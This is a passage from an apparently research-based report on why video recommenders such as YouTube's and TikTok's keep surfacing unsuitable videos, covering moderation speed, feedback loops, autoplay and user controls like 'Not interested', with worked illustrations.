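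TikTok reports that in the first quarter of 2026 it removed 94.9% of the rule-breaking videos it found in South Africa within 24 hours of posting. The figure for Kenya was 96.3%, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations* (2026). The rest, about 61,000 videos in South Africa and 33,000 in Kenya, stayed up for more than a day, which can be long enough for a video on a short-video feed to reach a large audience.

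*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) cites a much less favourable figure. In a 2025 study by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest came over 30 days after the content was created. This doesn't contradict YouTube's figures on views, because a video can go unwatched for months before it is removed. Some late decisions may also follow rule changes. For example, YouTube began restricting some videos of graphic fictional violence to adults in March 2025, and reviewers could not have applied that rule earlier.

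About three-quarters of the videos YouTube removed in 2018 had no views, compared with 55% in late 2024. The fall may mean that YouTube has become slower at catching videos, but Google warns that changes to the service, the number of users and outside events can also affect such figures.

### When a video suits only some viewers

A filter that labels each video as suitable or unsuitable must give it the same label for every viewer. This works for videos that nobody should see, but not for those whose suitability depends on the viewer and the session, such as horror films, which are fine for most adults.

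Age settings solve part of this problem. YouTube Kids has separate settings for children up to four, ages five to eight, and ages nine to twelve. De Water used the youngest setting and still found videos about death, reproduction, complex numbers and stock splits. Some of these, such as the videos about complex numbers, are harmless to a toddler, but a video about death might be frightening. Even if every video were in the right group, some could still frighten some children, because children of the same age differ in what scares them.

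The platform also has to know who is watching. If people don't say that they are under 18, YouTube estimates their age from their account activity, and it keeps the protections for minors on until it is confident that they are adults. But a small child often watches on a parent's phone. YouTube may then correctly conclude that the account belongs to an adult and recommend videos to the child as it would to the parent.

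People in different countries also disagree about what is harmful. In a 2021 survey by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Eltaher and colleagues, people in eight countries ranked 66 types of online harm. People in Vietnam and Indonesia considered selling marijuana very serious, while people in the United States and Brazil considered it fairly minor. A single worldwide threshold would be too strict for some countries or too lenient for others.

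Viewer reports don't fully solve this either. Li and colleagues estimate that YouTube removes only about 37% of the videos users report, which they treat as a sign of inconsistent moderation. But reviewers and viewers may be applying different standards. YouTube's reviewers judge a reported video against its general rules, so they can be right to leave up a video that a parent correctly considers unsuitable for a four-year-old.

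Health is harder to take into account than age. Li and colleagues point out that videos within the rules can still harm people with eating disorders or post-traumatic stress disorder. For example, if 2% of 100,000 teenagers have an eating disorder, a system might identify 80% of them from their viewing but wrongly flag 5% of the others. It would protect 1,600 teenagers with an eating disorder, miss 400, and hide diet and fitness videos from 4,900 without one. The platform would also be guessing at a medical condition that most teenagers would want to keep private.

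The families' home videos from Brazil are a different problem because the people at risk are the children in them. YouTube can find such videos. It told Ofcom in a letter that it uses machine learning to identify hundreds of millions of videos of minors that break no rules, so that it can turn off their comments. This keeps predatory viewers from commenting but doesn't by itself stop the recommender from showing them the videos. The same videos are suitable for a grandparent to watch, so a filter would have to judge the viewer rather than the video.

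### When the harm comes from repetition

One video about losing weight may not harm a teenager, but 40 in a row might. A filter that judges each video separately cannot prevent this at any threshold, because each of the 40 is acceptable on its own.

YouTube has rules for some of these cases. In autumn 2023, YouTube introduced limits on how often it recommends certain videos to teenagers. YouTube describes these videos as "innocuous in a single view" but possibly a problem for some young viewers who see them repeatedly. There were three categories at first:

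- videos that compare physical features and present some types as better than others
- videos that idealise certain fitness levels or body weights
- videos of social aggression, such as intimidation and fights without physical contact

In March 2025, YouTube expanded the types of videos it spreads out using what it calls a dispersion model. It added unrealistic financial advice, delinquent behaviour, and videos that portray teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule others.

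Suppose that 5% of the videos in a library idealise certain bodies. A teenager who watches 50 randomly chosen videos a day would see ten or more of these on fewer than one day in 1,000. If the recommender detects an interest in them and raises their share of the teenager's feed to 30%, the teenager would see ten or more on 96% of days. The library is the same in both cases, and no video has been misclassified. The repetition comes from personalisation, which also filled the feeds of the accounts in *The Looks Trap* with videos about body image.

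To limit repetition, a platform has to decide which videos belong together, how many are too many, and over what period to count them. If weight and facial features were separate categories, each with a limit of ten videos a day, a teenager could still watch nine videos about each. A limit on one platform also doesn't include what the teenager has just watched on another.

YouTube hasn't published evidence that its limits work. Chapman and Steinberg note that Google's 2025 risk assessment for the European Union describes the limits without showing how much they reduce repeated exposure. An internal 2024 strategy document still listed "low quality content recommendations" that can normalise unhealthy beliefs or behaviours among the biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on YouTube. This doesn't prove that the limits failed, because they were still new and covered only a few topics. In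 the letter to Ofcom, YouTube maintains that its systems are a net positive for younger users but gives no figures for the effect of the limits.

### What better models could change

Better models would reduce the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a future filter caught 99.9% of unsuitable videos and wrongly blocked only 0.1% of good ones. In the library of one million, it would miss five unsuitable videos and block about 1,000 good ones. A child who watched 50 random videos a day would have about a 9% chance of seeing an unsuitable one within a year, down from 99%. Most children would see none that year, but among a million such children, about 90,000 would still see at least one.

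A reliable model could also shorten the delay before review. If it could check each video in full at upload and rarely needed a person's opinion, far fewer doubtful videos would have to wait. It would still miss some new kinds of unsuitable video until someone recognised the problem and changed the rules.

More detailed labels would help with the other causes too, though less directly. If a model could record that a cartoon contains a frightening scene or that a fitness video recommends fasting, the platform could count such videos and limit repetition more precisely. Parents could also choose what to exclude. But even an accurate description of a video doesn't show who is watching it or what condition they are in.

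### Lists of approved videos

A platform can instead show only videos that someone has approved. YouTube Kids lets parents limit a child's profile to videos and channels they have chosen. Its ordinary settings use automated filters, human review and parents' feedback to select from a much larger collection.

A parent's list of approved videos can contain the same proportion of unsuitable ones as a filtered library, but it is short enough to check again. If a parent picked 2,000 videos from the library of one million and made mistakes at the same rate as the filter that catches 95%, the list would contain an average of 0.5 unsuitable videos. If a second person independently caught 95% of the remaining unsuitable videos, more than 97% of such lists would contain none. Autoplay restricted to a list with none could run all day without reaching an unsuitable video.

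At three minutes per video, one round of checking would take 100 hours. Checking YouTube's 20 million daily uploads at that rate would take a million hours a day, the work of 125,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Parents can save time by choosing well-known programmes or approving whole channels, but approving a channel is less safe if the approval also covers future videos that nobody has checked.

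A list also accounts for most differences between viewers, because a parent usually knows what frightens a particular child. Stöcker and Preuss's doubts about complete prevention are therefore weakest for a small, carefully checked collection. But a list doesn't stop a child from watching the same kind of video for hours, or help a family whose home video is reaching strangers elsewhere on the platform. A list of 2,000 videos is also only one ten-millionth of what YouTube offers, and a teenager who wants to explore new interests would probably find it too small.

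## Why recommending similar videos brings unsuitable ones back

A list of approved videos stays the same until a parent changes it. An ordinary recommender keeps changing its suggestions as it learns from what people watch, and this learning is a main reason why Stöcker and Preuss called complete prevention "very hard if not infeasible". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A recommender has to learn from what people watch.
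2. The similarity it learns reflects who watches what, not who should.
3. People watch some of its unsuitable suggestions.
4. The recommender treats those views as evidence that the videos belong together.
5. Unsuitable suggestions therefore keep coming back while it learns this way, and nobody can exclude them completely.

Stöcker and Preuss add that a platform handles so much data that it must trade accuracy for speed, so it will always make some errors. Evidence supports most of these steps, but they don't justify so strong a conclusion.

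### Learning from what people watch

A platform could avoid this kind of learning by showing everyone the most popular videos, but that isn't necessarily safer. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared several recommenders on films and fan fiction with content warnings, such as one for blood and gore. It measured how much more often each recommender suggested items with a warning than they appeared in the user's own history. For films, recommending the most popular titles increased exposure the most. A method that learned each person's tastes did best, suggesting items with warnings less often than they appeared in people's histories. For fan fiction, random recommendations did worst and a personalised method again did best.

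This also qualifies the claim about similarity. If people who dislike gore choose different films from people who don't mind it, a recommender can use their choices as evidence of suitability, without labels. This is less helpful for a toddler whose household plays both a cartoon and its violent parody. The comparison also relied on past choices, so it doesn't show what happens once recommendations influence what people choose.

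A recommender can also learn from views of videos it didn't suggest. Covington and Adams trained YouTube's 2016 system on all YouTube viewing, including videos watched on other websites. Views that begin with a search or a link from a friend reduce the effect of the recommender's own mistakes.

### Watching the mistakes

People don't reliably skip videos they don't want. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of viewing on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, by 7,601 people who had reported a video or asked not to see more like it at least once. These people watched about as much of the videos they reported as of those they didn't. In both groups, they skipped many videos almost immediately and watched many others to the end.

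Kuaishou sometimes showed a person the same video twice. When people reported a video both times, they watched it for an average of 7.7 seconds the first time, compared with 2.7 seconds for videos they never reported. Some of the extra time may come from the reporting itself, which takes several taps. But a recommender that uses only watch time can't distinguish a viewer who is enjoying a video from one who is trying to report it.

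Reports are also rare. Six in ten of these people reported fewer than one video in 1,000, and the group excludes anyone who reported nothing that month. Kuaishou still showed about 8% of the group a video they had already reported. Many of the reported videos were probably just annoying, so the data don't show how people react to frightening or harmful ones in particular.

### Treating views as evidence

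Google engineers Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) point out in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* that someone may watch a video simply because the system ranked it high. A model that learns from such views becomes biased towards its own earlier choices, creating a feedback loop. The engineers added a small component to estimate this bias and remove it from the ranking. A platform could treat autoplay in the same way, as an extreme case of people watching a video because of its position. Counting a view as evidence of interest is therefore a design choice, although the engineers called the best way to correct for the bias an open question.

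A large experiment suggests how much a few views can matter. Luo, Yao and Zhang (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the recommender slightly raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

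About 18% of the first group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. But the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and still 3.6% more eight weeks later. The share of gaming videos in their feeds also rose by about 4% of its usual level and stayed there for the next eight weeks, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities and entertainment that the recommender had underestimated. The recommender then adjusted the feeds, even though the boost had ended. Another possibility is that some people got into the habit of staying up late, when they watch different things. Videos about celebrities gained only 0.6% in the later weeks, much less than gaming videos. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by 93%,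 a large increase to attribute to one clip of under 30 seconds.

The random assignment shows that briefly changing what people are offered can affect their feeds for weeks. An unsuitable suggestion might have a similar effect if enough people watch it, but the experiment doesn't test this because the reminders were harmless.

### An illustration with odds

Whether an error spreads or dies out depends on how often people watch it compared with everything else. The following illustration uses invented numbers and doesn't describe any real platform. Suppose that a recommender makes its suggestions in proportion to what people watched in the previous round. Then

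new odds = old odds × (watch rate of unsuitable suggestions / watch rate of suitable ones)

The odds are the number of unsuitable suggestions for each suitable one, so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

If people watch unsuitable suggestions a fifth as often as suitable ones, the ratio is 0.2, and after ten rounds the unsuitable share falls from 1% to about one in a billion. At a ratio of 1, the share stays at 1%. At a ratio of 1.4, the odds grow about 29-fold (1.4¹⁰), and the share reaches 23%.

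Autoplay changes the ratio because the videos it starts count as views even though nobody chose them. If autoplay starts the next suggestion with probability *a*, and the viewer would otherwise accept it with probability *w*, the watch rate is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *w*. The table sets *w* to 0.5 for suitable videos and 0.1 for unsuitable ones, the acceptance rates in Stöcker and Preuss's mixed test. In the last column, the recommender also makes one new unsuitable suggestion for every 1,000 suitable ones in each round.

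| Chance that autoplay starts the next video | Ratio | Share after ten rounds, from 1% | Long-run share with new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 in a billion | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 1 in 4 million | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.05% | 0.37% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.65% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1% | Keeps rising |

Autoplay moves the ratio towards 1 but never past it. By itself, it keeps old errors in circulation for longer and lets new ones accumulate. An error grows without new ones only if people watch unsuitable suggestions at a higher rate than suitable ones, as the viewers whom YouTube led to the Brazilian families' home videos presumably did. Autoplay would slow the growth for such a group. If they accept 70% of the unsuitable suggestions and 50% of the others, the ratio is 1.4 without autoplay and 1.13 when autoplay starts half of the videos.

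The last column also shows a weakness in the argument. Even if nobody ever watched an unsuitable suggestion, the share would stay at 0.1%, because the recommender keeps making new mistakes. Learning from views only determines how many times each mistake comes back.

A real recommender is more complicated and may learn from dislikes, give less weight to views that end early, or learn different things about different viewers. How often it retrains also matters. Stöcker and Preuss note that frequent updates help errors spread quickly, as well as new hits. Ten rounds would take ten days with daily retraining but ten weeks with weekly retraining.

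### When watching changes what people want

In the illustration, people's tastes stay fixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when each recommendation changes those tastes. In the paper's model, a person has an interest *μ* in each item, positive if they like it and negative if they don't. A recommender shows a few items at a time, and the person's response raises or lowers their interest in those items.

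Jiang and colleagues measure how far a person's interests have moved from where they started:

distance = √(sum over all items of (*μ* now − *μ* at the start)²)

They call the interests weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks again, and strongly degenerate if it goes to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any given limit.

They proved that weak degeneracy is certain under mild conditions. The recommender must keep showing the item forever, and interest must always have some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Their proof for strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest has a maximum size, that very high interest keeps rising on average by at least some fixed amount, and that very low interest keeps falling in the same way.

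In the simplest version, interest after each showing is

next *μ* = (1 + *k*) × *μ* + *b*

where *k* and *b* are constants. With *k* = 0.1, *b* = 0 and a starting interest of 1, it grows to about 117 after 50 showings. With *k* = −0.1, it falls to 0.005, as when someone gradually tires of a subject. The factor 1 + *k* works like the ratio in the illustration, since growth depends on whether it is above 1.

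In this theory, the viewer's reactions determine whether interests become extreme, and the recommender mainly controls how fast. Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders that each chose five of 100 items, 5,000 times in a row. Interests became extreme fastest when the recommender always picked the items whose appeal was growing fastest, a strategy that also maximised clicks in the long run. They did so slowest when recommendations were random. Every recommender except the random one soon suggested only the five most self-reinforcing items.

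In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, interest seems to run to an extreme for only about half of the items, although they say it must do so for all of them. For each item, they drew a random number from −0.01 to 0.01 to set how interest responds to a click. If the number is negative, clicking lowers interest and ignoring the item raises it, which pulls interest back towards the middle.

The theory also leaves out similarity. Jiang and colleagues treat the items as independent, so in the theory, watching a cartoon can't increase a child's interest in a parody of it. The theory therefore doesn't explain how someone gets from suitable videos to unsuitable ones. It applies better to a teenager whose interest in videos about his looks grows each time he watches one. An extreme interest, such as one in carpentry, may also be harmless.

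### Harm outside the recommendations

A recommender can affect harm even if it never suggests anything harmful. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, assume a perfect filter, so that harmful items exist only elsewhere. A person either accepts a recommendation or goes off to find something independently. Each item has a score of exp(*u* · *v*), the same form as in YouTube's 2016 system, where *u* describes the person and *v* the item. The chance of harm is

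harm = (1 − *p*) × (total score of harmful items / total score of all items)

where *p* is the chance that the person accepts a recommendation. The recommender tries to maximise *p* − *λ* × harm, and a larger *λ* gives more weight to avoiding harm.

If tastes never change, *λ* makes no difference to the best choice of recommendations, so a company could add a penalty for harm to its objective and end up with the same recommendations as before. This is because the most attractive recommendations are also the safest, since they keep people from looking elsewhere. For example, if harmful items account for 20% of the total score, raising *p* from 70% to 80% reduces the chance of harm from 6% to 4%.

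This changes when people come to resemble what they watch. In the model, a person's next profile is a weighted average:

next *u* = *β* × original *u* + *α* × *v* + (1 − *α* − *β*) × current *u*

Here *v* is the item the person has just chosen. A recommendation that people readily accept may now move their tastes closer to harmful items, so the most attractive recommendation is no longer always the safest. Chee and colleagues also proved that an obvious solution can fail badly. It alternates between finding the best recommendations for a person's current profile and working out what profile those recommendations will lead to. The first step treats tastes as fixed, so the penalty for harm again makes no difference.

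They therefore designed a method that accounts for the change in tastes from the start, which requires knowing where a person's profile will settle. They proved that there is exactly one such point if the numbers describing the items are small enough. This condition is very strict. With 100 films and 12 numbers per film, as in their experiments, people would have to be almost indifferent between films to meet it. In practice, the simulated profiles settled anyway.

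The experiments used film ratings from 100 people in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or frightening scenes. Compared with recommendations that assumed fixed tastes, the new method reduced the chance of harm by 15 to 31%, with the largest reduction in science fiction, from 5.4% to 3.7%. Simulated viewers also accepted more recommendations in every genre, so reducing harm didn't mean fewer clicks for the platform. These gains depend on the assumed rule for how tastes change, which Chee and colleagues didn't test on real viewers. A severe rating doesn't mean that a film would harm an adult who chose it.

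This model has a perfect filter, so someone who accepts every recommendation is never harmed. It therefore doesn't describe cases where autoplay shows a sleeping viewer a video that the filter missed. It is more relevant to a teenager who watches permitted fitness videos and then searches for dangerous diets.

Newer work has extended these models. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reviews a 2021 model in which content-based recommendations made opinions more extreme, which increased engagement and sped up the process. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lets simulated users decline recommendations depending on their changing opinions, and looks for policies that limit how far those opinions drift. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes several loops that connect users, creators and the recommender and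 amplify biases. It proposes treating them as a control problem, in which a designer steers a changing system over time instead of judging each recommendation separately. On this view, designers need to manage how the system learns from behaviour, but the loops won't necessarily run out of control.

### Similarity or watch time

Recommending similar videos can lead viewers to extremes even when the recommender doesn't aim to maximise watch time. The recommender in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' model had no such goal, yet viewers who picked at random still drifted towards the extremes. A goal like that can make a feedback loop much worse, though. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that maximised long-run clicks reached extremes fastest.

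Counting only the views that satisfy people could lower the ratio in the odds illustration. Suppose that people watch 60% of both suitable and unsuitable suggestions, which gives a ratio of 1. If they are satisfied with 80% of the suitable videos they watch but only 20% of the unsuitable ones, the ratio falls to 0.25. YouTube says that its system is meant to help people find videos that they want to watch and that "will give them value". But the system can't learn whether a video has value from a sleeping viewer, and it can learn very little from a toddler. This goal also would not have protected the Brazilian families from viewers who were satisfied with what they watched.

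### Random exploration

Recommenders sometimes show people videos outside their known interests to test whether they like them. If a recommender wrongly predicts that a child likes frightening cartoons, showing other videos can help correct the mistake by giving the child a chance to respond to something else. The campaign with the sleep reminders may have worked this way, although it revealed something that kept people up at night.

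Exploration can also speed up the drift to extremes. When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to a recommender that knew people's interests exactly, interests became extreme faster, because the recommender sometimes came across items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Adding more randomness slowed the process. Their best remedy was to explore continuously and have a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to appear very often. YouTube has plenty of new videos, but this may not help if a person is interested in a kind of video, since a new video about extreme dieting could reinforce the same interest as an old one.

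Trying random videos also exposes some people to unsuitable ones directly. If 0.5% of a library is unsuitable for a child and one suggestion in 100 is random, the child gets an unsuitable video this way once in 20,000 suggestions. At 50 videos a day, that is about once every 400 days. A million such children would get a total of 2,500 unsuitable videos a day. A platform could reduce this by picking random suggestions only from videos it has already checked.

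### Preventing most cases or every case

Preventing every unsuitable recommendation is much harder than preventing most of them. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, represent a platform as a network in which each video links to its recommended videos. A simulated viewer follows the links at random and has a fixed chance of stopping after each video. The total exposure to harm is

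exposure = **1**ᵀ(*I* − *P*)⁻¹*c*

The matrix *P* contains the chance of moving from any video to any other, and *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse gives the average number of visits to each video from each starting point. The list *c* contains each video's harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, and multiplying by **1**ᵀ adds up the results for all starting points.

For example, if a viewer has a 10% chance of stopping after each video, they watch an average of nine videos after the first. If 2% of recommendations are fully harmful, whichever video the viewer is on, they see an average of 0.18 harmful videos per session. If autoplay lowers the chance of stopping to 4%, they watch an average of 24 videos after the first, and 0.48 of those are harmful.

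A platform can reduce exposure to unsuitable videos by replacing some of the links between videos. Coupette and colleagues proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large network. But they wrote a program that finds a good set with little computation by repeatedly making the single most useful replacement. On YouTube recommendation networks with several hundred thousand links, 100 replacements cut exposure in half, and the new recommendations were at least 95% as relevant as the old ones.

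The program needs information on how harmful each video is, so it can't fix errors that nobody has noticed. The networks also stayed fixed, whereas a real platform's recommender might restore a removed link the next time it was retrained on viewing data, unless a permanent rule prevented it.

De Toni and colleagues propose such a rule. Their method removes suggestions that score below a threshold, and uses past reports to set the threshold so that the average share of unwanted videos stays below a chosen limit. The method can fail completely if the score is predicted interest. Suppose that a recommender scores one video at 5 and three others at 1, and the viewer hates only the first. Raising the threshold removes the three good videos before the bad one. A separate prediction of whether the viewer will report a video is more useful, because the method can then remove a video even if its predicted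 interest is high.

To set the threshold, the method checks *n* past records and requires

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (unwanted share in the records) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With 999 records and a limit of 1%, the unwanted share in the records must be no more than about 0.9%. The extra 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the next case being worse than the recorded ones. If viewers' behaviour stays the same, the guarantee holds on average with any recommender. It doesn't ensure that each viewer will stay below the limit, and a feedback loop that changes viewers' behaviour could invalidate it. The method also depends on viewers reporting unwanted videos, which toddlers and people who are asleep don't do.

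A limit of zero can never satisfy this formula, because 1/(*n* + 1) is always above zero, so the only option is to remove every ordinary suggestion or replace it with something safer. De Toni and colleagues tested replacements that the person had already watched without reporting. This preserved recommendation quality better than removing videos did, and it kept the unwanted share within the chosen limits on the Kuaishou data. A few people reported a video only on the second viewing, so the method has to leave out videos that the person skipped the first time.

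Stöcker and Preuss's use of "infeasible" is therefore justified for a recommender that keeps offering unfamiliar videos and has to predict who will be upset by them. A recommender that offers only videos the viewer has already watched or a parent has checked can bring unsuitable recommendations close to zero, but the viewer then discovers very little.

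## What reduces inappropriate recommendations, and by how much

A platform that offers more than a short list of approved videos can't exclude every unsuitable recommendation, but it can reduce their number by limiting autoplay, responding when viewers reject a video, or ranking its suggestions differently. Some of these measures have large effects on the homepage but almost none on the up-next list, where autoplay gets its videos.

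### Limiting autoplay

If autoplay is as troublesome as Stöcker and Preuss argue, the simplest remedy is to remove it. In the odds illustration, which uses invented numbers, removing an autoplay that starts half of all videos lowers the long-run share of unsuitable suggestions from 0.37% to 0.12%. This benefit depends on viewers choosing better than the recommender does. Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied the histories of people who watched far-right videos and found that their own choices were further right than the top of the up-next list. For these viewers, turning autoplay off could increase the share of far-right videos they watch.

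A milder measure is to cap the number of consecutive videos, which YouTube's existing time limits on unattended autoplay already do indirectly. If each video lasts ten minutes, extending the 30-minute mobile limit to Wi-Fi would shorten a session from 24 videos to three. If 2% of the videos at each step are problematic and the steps are independent, the chance that a session includes at least one problematic video would fall from 38% to 6%.

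All of that reduction comes from playing fewer videos. A cap makes the remaining videos more suitable only if later recommendations are worse than earlier ones. Haroon and colleagues found that the share of recommendations from problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. If the rise was steady and autoplay plays typical recommendations, ten autoplayed videos would include an average of 0.185 from problematic channels. A cap of three would cut this to 0.04, a reduction of 78%. But a child who restarts autoplay after every third video, and still watches ten, would see an average of about 0.13, which is only 28% less. A cap therefore helps most when the viewer doesn't restart autoplay, for example because they have fallen asleep.

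Experiments on watch time have the same limitation. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced their average daily viewing and average session length. But Netflix's autoplay typically starts the next episode of a series the viewer has already chosen, whereas YouTube's can start a video from an unfamiliar creator on another subject. The study and the 8% rise in desktop watch time when YouTube launched autoplay both support the claim that autoplay prolongs viewing, but neither shows whether the extra videos were less suitable than the others.

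To test whether turning off autoplay reduces how many unsuitable videos people watch, YouTube could turn it off for a random group of users and have reviewers label what they and a control group watched. It would need to compare both the number of unsuitable videos watched per day and their share of all videos watched. If the number fell but the share didn't, people would be watching fewer videos overall.

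Turning autoplay off by default, as YouTube does for teenagers and in YouTube Kids, keeps the feature available to people who want it. The effect depends on how many teenagers turn it back on, and the default doesn't help a small child who watches on a parent's account.

### Clearing an unwanted topic from YouTube

Viewers can also try to correct the recommender. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested how well YouTube's controls remove unwanted recommendations. In August 2022, they ran simulated accounts that filled their recommendations with an unwanted topic and then tried to clear it. The four topics were the alt-right (a white-nationalist movement), antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American left and the American right.

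Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each. It then repeated a single action 40 times, such as disliking a video or clicking "Not interested". The program saved the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video at the start, after the viewing and at the end. Each combination of topic and action had five accounts, and 139 of the 140 accounts ran successfully.

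The unwanted topics made up 2% to 11% of the homepage before the viewing and 20% to 37% afterwards. The table shows how much each action then changed a topic's share, averaged over the four topics.

| Action, repeated 40 times | Change on the homepage | Change beside a video |
|---|---|---|
| Only refreshing the homepage | +32% | −2% |
| Disliking recommended videos | −30% | −17% |
| Watching politically neutral news | −38% | −1% |
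| Disliking videos already watched | −45% | +24% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | −2% |
| Deleting videos from the watch history | −77% | −20% |
| "Not interested" | −88% | −9% |

Clicking "Not interested" reduced the unwanted topic from an average of 28.5% of the homepage to 3.5%. It worked least well for political-left content, which still made up 10% of the homepage. Accounts that only refreshed the page ended with the topic at 34%, so it didn't decline on its own.

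"Don't recommend channel" did little beyond blocking the channels that the account had rejected. Almost none of the remaining recommendations came from those channels, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16 to 24% of the homepage. This would be expected from a recommender that selects similar videos.

Deleting videos from the watch history was the second most effective action. The accounts deleted 40 videos after watching 40, which erased nearly all of their history, but antitheist videos only fell from 32% of the homepage to 24%.

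Each percentage for a single topic comes from about 50 recommendations to five accounts, so the order of the actions in the middle of the table is uncertain. But the reductions from "Not interested" were statistically significant for all four topics.

#### The list beside the video

None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video, which include the one that autoplay starts. This may be partly because each account always collected the list beside the same video, which was about the unwanted topic. Even before the accounts had watched anything else, 41% of the recommendations beside the videos from the political left were on the same topic as the video. The buttons might change the list beside a neutral video more, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

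If autoplay reaches an unwanted video, a viewer's earlier clicks on "Not interested" may do little to keep it from playing another.

#### Who uses the buttons

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube and weighted the answers by age and gender. About 44% hadn't known that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to stop them. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, while users of "Don't recommend channel" rated that button 4.1, although "Not interested" worked better in the test. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but only 38% of those who had received unwanted recommendations had used it to try to stop them.

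If awareness of the "Not interested" button is the same among people who get unwanted recommendations, about 46% of them use it (56% × 83%). Even if each of these users got the full 88% reduction, the average reduction across the whole group would be only about 41%. Most people also probably wouldn't click the button 40 times.

Participants in an earlier field experiment were less impressed with YouTube's controls. Liu and colleagues report that Ricks and McCrosky (2022) gave volunteers a browser button labelled "Stop Recommending", which secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons. "Don't recommend channel" led to the recommendations least similar to the rejected videos, but the participants the researchers surveyed and interviewed generally found the controls ineffective. The volunteers may have kept watching similar videos, whereas the simulated accounts consistently rejected their topic.

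#### Watching corrective videos

Another method is to watch videos that contradict the unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 audit by Tomlein and colleagues, in which accounts were recommended fewer conspiracy videos after watching many debunking videos. Srba and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*. They found that watching debunking videos could reverse a rise in recommended misinformation, though the effect varied by topic. The improvement was sometimes sudden, which suggests that YouTube was responding mostly to the most recently watched videos.

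A single video may redirect autoplay's up-next list, for better or worse. Watching debunking videos also takes much longer than pressing a button. The viewer has to find suitable ones, and there is no obvious debunking video for a child to watch after a violent cartoon parody.

### Rejecting videos on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's "Not interested" button in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They used the mobile app, which avoids a weakness of website audits, where TikTok may not register everything an account does.

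They also found a way to copy an account's history. While one account watched videos, their program recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok. It then altered the messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. This gave the new account the same history without playing any videos. The share of cooking videos in the feeds of four copies was statistically indistinguishable from the original's, and much higher than in the feeds of accounts with no history. The researchers could therefore give several accounts the same history and have each behave differently.

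One test used copies of an account that had watched cooking videos, and each copy scrolled through 200 more videos. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two pressed "Not interested".

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Compared with continued watching, skipping cut the share by almost half and the button cut it by 84%. With the button, the share was no longer significantly different from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

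Kaplan and colleagues then did 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five. The accounts using the button had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button worked even though TikTok normally treats watch time as a sign of interest.

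In the last part of each run, one account started watching the topic again while another with the same history kept rejecting it. If the first account got significantly more videos on the topic than the second, the researchers called this a relapse. Accounts that had only skipped videos relapsed in all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two betting runs. Accounts that had pressed "Not interested" relapsed in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run.

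When someone starts watching a topic they had rejected, they may have changed their mind, so a relapse is partly what a recommender should produce. To show that the old interest made a difference, the researchers would have needed a comparison account that had never shown the interest and began watching the topic at the same time. Its feed might have filled up just as quickly. Either way, the feed is a problem for someone trying to give up sports betting, because watching betting videos again can undo the effect of rejecting them.

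The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video. Cooking and fitness are easy topics to recognise, but a teenager who is getting more and more sad videos may not notice the pattern or want to stop it. A button also can't help viewers who are asleep or can't read.

### Moving harmful videos down the list

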